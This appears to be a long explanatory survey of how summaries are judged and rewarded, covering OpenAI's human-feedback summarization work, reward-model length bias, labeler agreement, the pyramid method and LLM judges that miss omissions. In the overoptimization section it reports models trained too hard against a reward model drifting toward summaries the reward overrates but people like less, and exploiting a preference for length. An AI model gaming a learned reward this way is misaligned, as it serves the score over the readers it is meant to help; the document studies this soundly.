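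GPT-4o also did the scoring in the 2026 experiment. On 20 test abstracts, its total scores agreed moderately well with those of two experts (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the experts gave four of the five abstracts used to develop the method no credit for reporting harms, while GPT-4o gave two of those four full credit. Some of the large gain in harms reporting could therefore come from lenient scoring.

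Even so, a journal can now check abstracts without paying someone to read every one. Abiola and colleagues put the cost of their procedure at about 12 cents per abstract. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (2025) used language models to check the full articles of more than 21,000 trials against CONSORT and found that many still lacked key items.

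These scores measure whether an item is present, and Abiola and colleagues did not check the numbers in all the rewritten abstracts against the articles. An abstract could earn full marks for stating how many patients the trial analysed even if the number was wrong, which is the first defect Pitkin and Branagan had warned authors about.

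## A reward learned from human comparisons of summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people choose between summaries, then trained models to write the kind those people chose, without using a checklist. They applied the method to news articles and Reddit posts. Their labelers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written reference summaries, but did not prefer them to the first three sentences of the source. Ziegler and colleagues described the trained models as "smart copiers".

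OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that Ziegler and colleagues had asked labelers only to ensure accuracy. Copied sentences are nearly always accurate, so the labelers preferred them, and the models learned to copy. The researchers suspected that some labelers also looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

Copying is not always a fault in a summary, and professional abstractors relied on it too. But the OpenAI researchers wanted something other than copying and had not told the labelers. Collecting 60,000 summarization labels did not make up for the missing instruction.

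### From Reddit posts to a reward

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, tried again with larger models and much closer supervision of the labelers. They wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were as good as possible in their own judgement. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. In Spärck Jones's terms, this defines an important part of the summary's purpose, because the summary has to replace its source.

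The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers started with about three million Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which limited the effect of length. The authors' summaries served as references.
2. They trained a language model to imitate the references. This "supervised" model was the starting point for everything that followed.
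3. Labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, written by its author or by various models. They first wrote down what they took each summary to mean without seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.
4. The researchers modified a copy of the supervised model to output a single number. They trained this reward model to predict the labelers' choices.
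5. Another copy of the supervised model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the writer to raise its scores.

The fifth step needs a restraint. The reward model has learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and its scores for very different text may mean nothing. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. For a post x and a summary y, the full reward was:

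R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score. The two π terms are the probabilities that the model in training and the supervised model would write y. If the model in training is 1,000 times as likely as the supervised one to write a summary, the logarithm is 6.9. With β = 0.05, the value in the main runs, the penalty is about 0.35 points.

The finished 6.7-billion-parameter model had an average logarithm of 14, which gave it a penalty of 0.7 points. On the reward model's scale, a summary that scores 0.7 points higher than another would win about 67% of comparisons, so the penalty was moderate.

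### Better summaries that were also longer

Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time, and those from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 70% of the time.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labelers gave a 7 for overall quality to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. Coverage ratings correlated closely with overall ratings, while every model scored well on coherence. The labelers seem to have mostly preferred summaries that included more of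 the important information.

A longer summary has more room for that information, and the feedback models had learned to write close to the length limit. To estimate the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the labelers' choices:

log odds that a beats b = s_a − s_b + c · log(length_a / length_b)

Each model has its own strength s, and c measures how much extra length helps. When the two summaries are equally long, the last term is zero, and the remaining terms give the predicted preference without any length advantage. With length controlled for, the larger feedback model's preference rate over the references fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

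The equation assumes that extra length helps every model equally, but the researchers' results on news articles cast some doubt on this. An extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 rating points for the larger feedback model, whose summaries averaged 175 characters, but only 0.14 for the reference summaries, which averaged 314. Added length probably helps less as summaries get longer.

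It is also unclear how much of the length effect is worth removing. Stiennon and colleagues called the trade-off between length and coverage arbitrary, and the right balance depends on the reader.

### How often people agreed

On pairs from the smaller supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). Random choices would agree half the time. The labelers had evidently learned to choose much as a researcher would, but this doesn't establish that the researchers' taste in summaries was sound.

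Suppose every pair contains a better summary and each person independently picks it 83% of the time. Two people then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other at this rate in the training data. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three labelers would match a researcher's choice 78% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%.

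These agreement rates, like a difference in reward, could equally come from people who want different kinds of summary. Discussion raised agreement much more than voting did, and researchers who talked the comparisons over agreed about 95% of the time. Some may have given in to a colleague, but discussion also lets people decide which considerations should count, and a written rule could do that in advance.

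The researchers usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more pairs of summaries. For most pairs, the dataset therefore doesn't show whether a second labeler would have disagreed.

### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of summaries where they knew, or thought they knew, which was better. For one test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other people compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model, or the human judges, favoured the summary expected to be better.

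| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improved by an edit | before the edit | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| improved by an edit that shortened it | before the edit | – | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| original | people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | – |
| post's title | the title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% | – |
| reference summary of an embarrassing story | the same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% | – |

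The models did well on swapped roles, where changing a few words reverses who did what to whom. A score that counts shared words would barely change.

The last row is more worrying because its posts come from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, so the added question misrepresents them. The smaller reward model still scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where such questions are common, so the model had probably learned that good summaries often end with one. The larger model did better on the added question but much worse on the repeated title.

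The second row shows the length bias. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. An appendix to the paper gives these figures as 76.2% and 66.0%. When the improved version was longer, the rates in the appendix were almost equal, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the model. A model trained on this reward has an incentive to keep words that a good editor would cut.

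Labelers slightly preferred longer summaries. On pairs from the larger supervised model, labelers chose the longer summary 57% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60% of the time. On pairs from the smaller model, both figures were 54%. Even a small bias can matter, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

### Training too hard on the score

To see how far they could trust the reward, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of it, using weaker and weaker penalties for drifting. Labelers preferred the summaries that came from light training. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

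The formula for the full reward suggests why. The model that maximizes this reward gives each summary its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that covers this reward as a special case.

Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one summary an extra 0.1 points. In theory, the mistake makes that summary about 1.3 times as likely relative to the others when β = 0.35, the value in one of the early runs, and 7.4 times as likely when β = 0.05. Real training doesn't fully reach this theoretical optimum, but when the penalty is weak, small scoring errors still lead the model to produce the overrated kinds of summary often.

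Measures that aren't learned can also be overoptimized. In another experiment, the researchers had the smaller supervised model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one that scored highest, either on a reward model or on ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The summaries stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, when they were selected by ROUGE.

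Both scores became less useful for telling summaries apart as the summaries improved. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries but only 50%, no better than chance, on the feedback model's. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell from about 70% to 62%. Labelers also agreed with each other less often on the feedback model's summaries, 60% (±6) of the time. Training had removed many of the obvious faults, so the remaining differences were harder to judge.

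### The instructions behind the choices

After the 2019 project, the researchers wrote detailed instructions for comparing summaries, gave labelers paid training, explained their own choices on sample pairs and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' judgments often enough, and dismissed the worst performers.

The instructions for comparing summaries named six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Those listed earlier generally mattered more. Labelers were to learn the finer trade-offs through practice and feedback, much as trainee abstractors learned from a supervisor's corrections.

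The order of the list can decide a comparison. One post was by a bride who was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. She feared she would cry in front of her future mother-in-law and offend her, and she also had trouble organizing her bridesmaids. One summary covered both worries but wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other mentioned only her fear of crying and causing offense, and was entirely accurate. Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

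The majority's choice is defensible because essence was at the top of the labelers' list. Under ISO 214 or its American counterpart, the first summary would break the rule against added claims, though the second would fail to give the main content. The instructions ranked the criteria but set no minimum standard of accuracy for the winning summary.

The instructions for the separate seven-point ratings were stricter. Any statement that the post didn't support, however small, limited the accuracy score to 5, and a substantial one meant a 4. The flea-post summary that listed Comfortis among the failing products would therefore get 5 at most. But the reward model learned only from the comparisons, where an inaccurate summary could win whenever the alternative seemed worse.

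### A length budget for book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, rewrote the instructions for novels. Their models summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The same instructions applied to labelers who wrote sample summaries and to those who compared the models' summaries. A dash in the table means the instructions have no rule on that point.

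| Point | Reddit comparisons, 2020 | Reddit ratings, 2020 | Books, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | represent the post well | 4 out of 7 if an important piece is missing | leave out nothing more important than what is included |
| Minor details | be short and to the point | – | penalize them |
| Unsupported statements | give the same information as the post | 5 out of 7 at most | reflect the passage faithfully throughout |
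| Purpose of the original | serve the same purpose | match it, as part of coverage | – |
| Length | be short | – | judge each summary for its own length |

The book definition of coverage is the most exact. A summary fails if a labeler can find a detail in it less important than something it leaves out. This test works for summaries of any length, whereas under the Reddit definition a very short summary of a complicated post will almost certainly miss something important.

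The rule on length applied the same idea to comparisons. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, labelers had to imagine that each writer had been given that many tokens and decide who had used them better. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on judged quality, so they didn't need the statistical correction from 2020. The task and the models had also changed, so the instruction may not fully explain the result. Still, it was easy to add, and anyone can read it, unlike a correction inside a reward model.

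Some of the other guidelines would be familiar to an abstractor. Labelers were to mark uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]", which resembles ISO's rule on separating conjecture from fact. They were also to prefer the present tense and make clear who each pronoun referred to. At the upper levels, summaries were to describe larger themes instead of listing events.

Labelers checked each summary's accuracy only against the text the model had received. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model, given only the passage, reported a marriage proposal. A labeler with the same passage could easily have accepted this mistake, which could then have passed into every higher-level summary built from it.

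For the final evaluation, labelers read whole books. They gave a score of 6 out of 7 to a little over 5% of the best model's summaries, but on average they rated the models' summaries well below those written by other labelers. The models' summaries often left out important details and read more like lists of events.

### The definitions as prompts for LLM judges

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave LLM judges the 2020 definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality almost word for word, and asked for a score from 1 to 10. He and colleagues used the same prompt in 2026. Both papers come from one research group, so they are not evidence of how widely others use the definitions.

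The prompt omits the original instructions' limit of 5 out of 7 for any unsupported statement, so the accuracy rule is harder to audit. It also omits conciseness, which was in the instructions for comparisons but not in the definitions for ratings.

To check the judges, He and colleagues compared them with human preferences on a sample of 1,000 Reddit pairs. The best judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the human choice the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4 and 61% for the weakest judge, which has 8 billion parameters. The best results are about the same as the agreement between labelers and researchers in 2020, although the pairs were different and the dataset, which had been public for years, might have been in the judges' training data.

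Agreement was usually lower when a judge had to pick between two summaries directly, partly because their order affected the choice. Qwen2 72B matched the human choice 58% of the time when the summary people preferred came first and 85% when it came second. Scoring one summary at a time avoids this problem.

The length problem may have persisted after the judge changed. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4 Turbo compared the references with summaries from models trained by eight methods. Summaries from two methods won 98% of the time and averaged 250 and 409 characters. Those from the other six won between 66% and 80% of the time and averaged 146 to 207 characters. The longer summaries may have been better, but neither the training prompt nor the evaluation prompt included a rule penalizing padding.

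Recent work on reward models in general suggests that length bias is difficult to remove afterwards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also made the reward models worse at predicting preferences, and failures more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that existing methods often overcorrect. Its own tests use mathematics questions, whose answers can be made longer or shorter and still be correct. Summaries are harder to test this way because adding a sentence usually changes what the summary conveys.

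### Easy comparisons and contested ones

If disagreement among labelers is mostly noise, a developer should train on the pairs where everyone agrees. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using pairs from the 2020 comparisons that more than one person had judged. The 22 votes on one pair, about a road trip, split evenly, while all 22 votes on another, about dating a married man, went to the same summary.

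They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random selection. They trained a reward model on each set and compared its scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means that the scores and ratings put the summaries in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

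| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

"Relevance" here means the selection of important content, so it is the closest of the four to coverage. The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels matched the experts best on relevance and predicted held-out human choices most accurately. The one trained on unanimous pairs was best on factual consistency. A plausible explanation is that people readily agree when one summary has an obvious fault but disagree more about what a summary should include. If so, a developer who discards contested pairs would lose much of the information about selection.

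The lowest-agreement set did badly almost everywhere, as one would expect when the winning side of a vote is close to a coin toss.

Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that their random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set, yet the two resulting models scored 0.69 and 0.35 on factual consistency. If such similar data can produce such different results, chance may also explain part of the finer differences between the table's other rows. They also trained small summarizers against the four rewards. The spread set again did best, but they measured this with ROUGE, which had stopped tracking human choices on the better summaries in 2020.

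### No abstractor among the judges

None of these experiments had professional abstractors judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues recruited labelers through a freelancing site and two labeling companies. Twenty-one of them answered a survey that covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not experience in editing or abstracting. The researchers used their own judgement as the final authority.

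The reference summaries were also a weak standard of comparison. Reddit users wrote them for other Reddit users, and Wu and colleagues later remarked that they were often not good summaries of the posts. Beating them 70% of the time is an improvement, but it is little evidence of how the models would compare with an abstractor at a medical database.

The instructions also asked that a summary, unlike an abstract, keep the post's purpose and style, so a request for advice had to remain one. In one of the published examples, somebody asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The larger feedback model wrote in the first person, included the bicycle ride and the nerves, and ended with "Thanks!", which suits the forum. Someone writing an abstract would have cut the thanks and probably described the request in the third person.

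The closest thing to professional writing in the 2020 experiment was the highlights from news websites, used as reference summaries for news articles. Labelers gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, compared with 6.23 for the first three sentences of the articles. Adjusting for length removed most of the gap. The researchers were surprised and examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the highlights scored at least three points lower. Ten of the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. Thirteen left out a key point, often because their writers expected readers to have seen the headline. The labelers weren't shown the headlines, so they counted information as missing that the websites' readers already had.

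## What people overlook when they judge summaries

A reward model learns only from the choices labelers make, so it cannot learn to reward something they regularly overlook. Researchers have studied what people overlook by having several people judge the same text, and by comparing people's ratings with a separate count of the facts in each summary.

### Agreement on what is important

*The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared people with simple programs at picking representative sentences. Six judges each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20 sentences per article, or 8%. Judges agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time. These figures come from *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova,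 2003).

If six people each picked 20 sentences at random from a 100-sentence article, they would all pick the same sentence about once in every 150 articles, so 1.6 unanimous choices per article is far above chance. Rath and colleagues found that people varied less than chance would predict but much more than the programs, which chose sentences by their frequent words. Resnick (1961) suggested in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences* that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences.

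Judges may also disagree because nobody has told them what the summary is for. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, came close to testing this. They asked workers to summarize 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences each, and to highlight the sentences they used. In one version, workers covered whatever they thought most important. In the other, the summary had to answer three questions other people had written about the article. The table gives the average number of sentences per article that workers agreed on.

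| Workers who chose the sentence | Free choice | With three questions |
|---|---|---|
| all five | 0.028 | 0.251 |
| at least four | 0.213 | 0.712 |
| at least three | 0.627 | 1.392 |
| at least two | 1.695 | 2.404 |
| at least one | 5.413 | 4.524 |

All five workers agreed on about one sentence in every four articles when they had the questions, compared with about one in every 36 articles when they didn't. Workers with questions highlighted slightly more sentences each (1.9 against 1.6), which accounts for some of the difference. But they also chose fewer different sentences as a group, and each highlighted sentence received an average of 2.1 votes instead of 1.5.

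One of the articles was about the illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium, which failed to sell at auction. The questions were about the auction date, the owner and the year the letters went up. Both published summaries written with the questions include the owner and the dates, but neither includes the auctioneers' estimate of $300,000 to $600,000. One of the summaries written without the questions includes the lower figure. The questions made the summaries more alike, but not more useful to a collector who wanted to know the price.

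### Counting the facts in a summary

If several selections can be equally good, scoring a summary against a single model answer is unfair. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, describe a way of scoring that allows for this:

1. Several people summarize the same material.
2. Annotators look for information that recurs in these model summaries, however each writer worded it. Each piece, which may be as short as a word or as long as a clause, is a content unit.
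3. A unit's weight is the number of model summaries that contain it. In six summaries of an industrial espionage case, all six writers reported that a manager named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three gave the date, March 1993, which has a weight of 3.
4. An annotator marks the units that a new summary contains and adds up their weights.
5. The score is this total divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units.

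Suppose four writers produced two units with a weight of 4 and four with a weight of 3. A new summary contains one unit with a weight of 4, two with a weight of 3, and one fact that no writer mentioned, which counts as 0. Its total is 10. The best possible total for four units is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, so the score is 10/14, or 0.71. Six different combinations of four units would score a perfect 1, because both units with a weight of 4 can be combined with any two of the four units with a weight of 3.

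This score can be high even when a summary omits a lot. A summary with only one unit would also score 1 if that unit had a weight of 4. Nenkova and colleagues also defined a version that divides by the best total possible for a summary with the average number of units in the writers' summaries. If that average were six, the best total would be 20, and the one-unit summary would score 0.2.

The method needs model summaries from several writers. With only one model, a test summary's score could range from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on who wrote the model. The chance of misjudging how two summaries compared fell from 35% with one model to 14% with four and 10% with five.

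The weights measure how many writers mentioned a fact, which does not always match its importance. If only one writer in five mentions a drug's side effects, that content unit has a weight of 1, and a summary that omits it loses very little of its score. CONSORT, by contrast, lists harms as a required item, however few writers would have mentioned them. *QAPyramid* (2024) also objects that content units have no systematic definition, so annotators divide the same text differently.

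### Ratings that barely depended on the article

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the method and compared it with ordinary ratings. They split a single reference summary into units of one fact each, and crowd workers marked which of these units another summary contained. The basic score is the share of units present. The researchers also calculated a score with a penalty for length:

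score = (units present / all units) × e^(min(0, (1 − s/r) / α))

Here s and r are the lengths, in words, of the summary and the reference. A summary no longer than the reference has no penalty. With α = 2, for example, a summary 40% longer than the reference would keep e^(−0.2), or 82%, of its score. The researchers chose α so that the final scores no longer rose with length.

Workers from the same pool then rated summaries that 12 systems produced for 100 news articles, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first rated the summaries without seeing the article, then saw the article and rated how well each summary covered its important information. They also rated the summaries by comparing them with the reference. The table shows how closely the systems' average ratings tracked their penalized content scores and the length of their summaries.

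| What raters saw besides the summary | Correlation with content score | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| the article | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| the reference summary | 0.76 | −0.55 |

The near-zero correlations are less conclusive than they look because, with only 12 systems, the true values could plausibly be as high as 0.5. They also depend on the length penalty. Without it, the published averages for content score and length correlate at about 0.76, so raters who favoured longer summaries were often favouring summaries with more content.

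The penalty cannot explain the 0.93 correlation between ratings made with the article and ratings made without it. Seeing the article hardly changed which systems people preferred, although their task was to judge how well the summaries covered it. In a smaller check on four raters, each person's ratings with the article were closer to their own ratings without it (0.40) than to other people's ratings with it (0.19).

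Length doesn't explain the ratings of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, either. When raters could see the article, they gave GPT-3's summaries an average of 3.76 out of 5, the highest among four models. Yet those summaries contained only 27% of the content units, the lowest share. Summaries from BRIO, a model trained for news summarization, were almost the same length and contained 43% of the units, but averaged 3.49. The units came from one reference summary per article, so GPT-3 may have chosen other facts that were also worth including. Raters gave the reference summaries an average of only 2.94.

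### Separate ratings of newer models

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, suspected that a single overall rating mixes up fluent writing with informative content. They had crowd workers rate summaries by humans and by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four separate qualities. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's on coherence.

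A developer who trained on coherence alone would therefore have favoured GPT and Claude over the human writers. But when the same workers ranked the summaries by overall quality, they placed the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, so the difference in content still showed in their rankings. Rating informativeness separately may have made them pay more attention to it.

Human-written summaries are not always better than those written by models. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human reference summaries did substantially worse than the best models and worse than even the weakest small model. Reference summaries vary greatly in quality between datasets, so beating them means more on some datasets than on others.

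### Errors in confident writing

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied which faults lower an overall rating in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts for ten types of error. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time.

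The researchers then estimated how many points each type of error took off a rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. False statements and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered them much less, although misrepresenting the material in a summary means getting the article wrong. None of the ten error types covers missing content, so a summary could leave out an article's main finding and pass every check. The experiment therefore cannot measure how much omissions affect a rating.

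Even the separate checks were not fully independent. To test workers' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that a model had written for a different request. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge whether its statements were true regardless of the request. They probably formed a poor general impression of the text and let it affect their other answers.

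In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority. They checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowd workers missed some false statements and misrepresentations, and missed more when the text was assertive. Cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, but workers reported more errors in the cautious texts. The researchers acknowledged that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing.

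Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). Good writing may simply sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the ratings. Still, it suggests a problem for rules such as ISO's on separating conjecture from fact. A summary that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" becomes more assertive, and a labeler who trusts assertive writing is less likely to catch the change.

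### Easy reading against fuller content

Gibson found a similar conflict in how judges ranked the Brighton students' abstracts. The higher-ranked abstracts tended to have a lower lexical density, meaning they had fewer content words, such as nouns and main verbs. Judges described them as clear. Denser abstracts carried more information but were harder to process.

The judges weren't necessarily wrong, because an abstract that is hard to read may convey less in practice. They also didn't ignore content, which was one of the two reasons they gave most often, along with ease of reading. But a single ranking doesn't record whether an abstract won because it was fuller or easier to read.

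Gibson opens the thesis with two abstracts of it and asks readers which they prefer. The first lists what each part of the thesis covers and gives almost none of the findings. The second, more than twice as long, reports the number of abstracts and judges, the level of agreement and the results of testing several hypotheses. A busy reader might well choose the first, but a database that requires informative abstracts would have to reject it.

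Preferences among abstracts can also depend on the order in which people see them. Participants in *LLM or Human?* (2026) chose among three research abstracts, one written by a person, one edited by a language model and one generated by a model. They chose the edited version 45% of the time and each of the others 27% to 28% of the time. One participant praised the edited version's balance of "clarity and technical depth". But participants chose the abstract they saw first only 22% of the time, when chance would give about a third.

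### Why an omission is harder to notice

A rater who doubts a statement in a summary can search the source for that one claim. Nothing in the summary points to an omission, so to find one, the rater must know the source well enough to say what the summary should contain, then check for each item. Raters who judge mainly from the summary may catch a false statement because it sounds implausible, but they have little chance of catching an omission. The correlation of 0.93 between ratings with and without the article suggests that many raters judge mainly from the summary.

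Comparing two summaries reminds a rater of a missing fact only if one of them includes it. Suppose a model leaves side effects out of half its summaries at random. In 50% of pairs, one summary will mention side effects and the other will not. If the model leaves them out 90% of the time, this happens in only 18% of pairs, and in 81% neither summary mentions them. Comparisons are therefore least likely to correct an omission that a model makes nearly every time. Including summaries by other writers helps only if some of them mention the side effects.

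The experiments that measured this difference most directly planted omissions and tested language models. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of medical consultation notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They tested whether LLM judges, given the transcript, would rate the flawed copy below the original. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not make the judges usefully better at finding omissions.

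*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same pattern when models reviewed lists. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had planted in an answer key, but restored only 10% and 15% of the correct entries the researchers had deleted. A larger model restored 38%, but also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each list that was already complete.

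People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewing clinical notes caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. They take this as a sign that the gap between catching omissions and catching errors is characteristic of machine judges. But physicians may catch omissions because they already know what a note should contain, such as allergies and medication, and look for it without a written list. Someone comparing summaries of an unfamiliar Reddit post lacks that knowledge, so the result may not apply to ordinary labelers.

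Crowd workers find it hard to check even a claim they can see against a long source. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short texts based on longer descriptions. Experts checked a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that workers had marked information as false when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. Looking for omissions takes more effort, because the rater has to consider the whole source and not just one claim.

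### Trained raters and narrower questions

Many of these raters were crowd workers with brief instructions, so better preparation might remove some of the problems. Hosking and colleagues thought that selecting and training raters, and giving them good incentives, would help at least partly. The physicians' results and OpenAI's experience suggest the same. OpenAI's trained labelers agreed with its researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

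Raters can agree more when they are asked a narrower question. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had workers mark which content units a summary contained, and their agreement was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5, agreement was between 0.22 and 0.35. All of them had passed the same qualification test, so the higher agreement came from the change in task.

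A list of facts also makes omissions easier to check. In the 2026 research on conversation summaries, annotators reached an agreement of 0.86 when deciding whether a summary contained each listed fact, but only 0.63 when checking the summary's own statements against the conversation. One likely reason is that the first task involves searching a short summary and the second a long conversation. In both tasks, software highlighted the most relevant sentences and annotators could consult several language models on difficult cases, which may have raised their agreement.

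Listing the facts first also helped the LLM judges, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. It also wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes.

Written definitions can also improve agreement about which facts matter. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of medical details, agreement was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with a written one. The models and details also differed between the two tests, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. A clinician from outside the project later used the rubric without seeing the existing grades. The clinician matched nine of 12 grades exactly and differed by one grade on the other three.

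Someone still has to decide which facts go on the list. The models that drew up fact lists for the medical test found 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had listed for the same consultations. But the models' lists were longer, and the researchers had to add another step to separate core facts from background.

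## Training language models on written criteria

Training on written criteria usually requires a separate list of criteria for each prompt, and a run may use from a couple of thousand prompts to more than 100,000. People have written the lists for some of the smaller runs, but developers often have one language model draft them and another grade the answers against them. The main experiments used medical and scientific questions or general requests to a chatbot. Very few involved summaries, so most conclusions about summarization drawn from them rely on analogy.

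### From a question to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. **Writing the criteria.** A stronger model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes a list, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid.
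2. **Answering.** The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. **Marking.** An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a program computes the weighted share met. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. In another version, the judge reads the list and gives one rating from 1 to 10.
4. **Updating.** The program compares each answer with the others in its group and makes the model more likely to write the better ones.

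The size of each update depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

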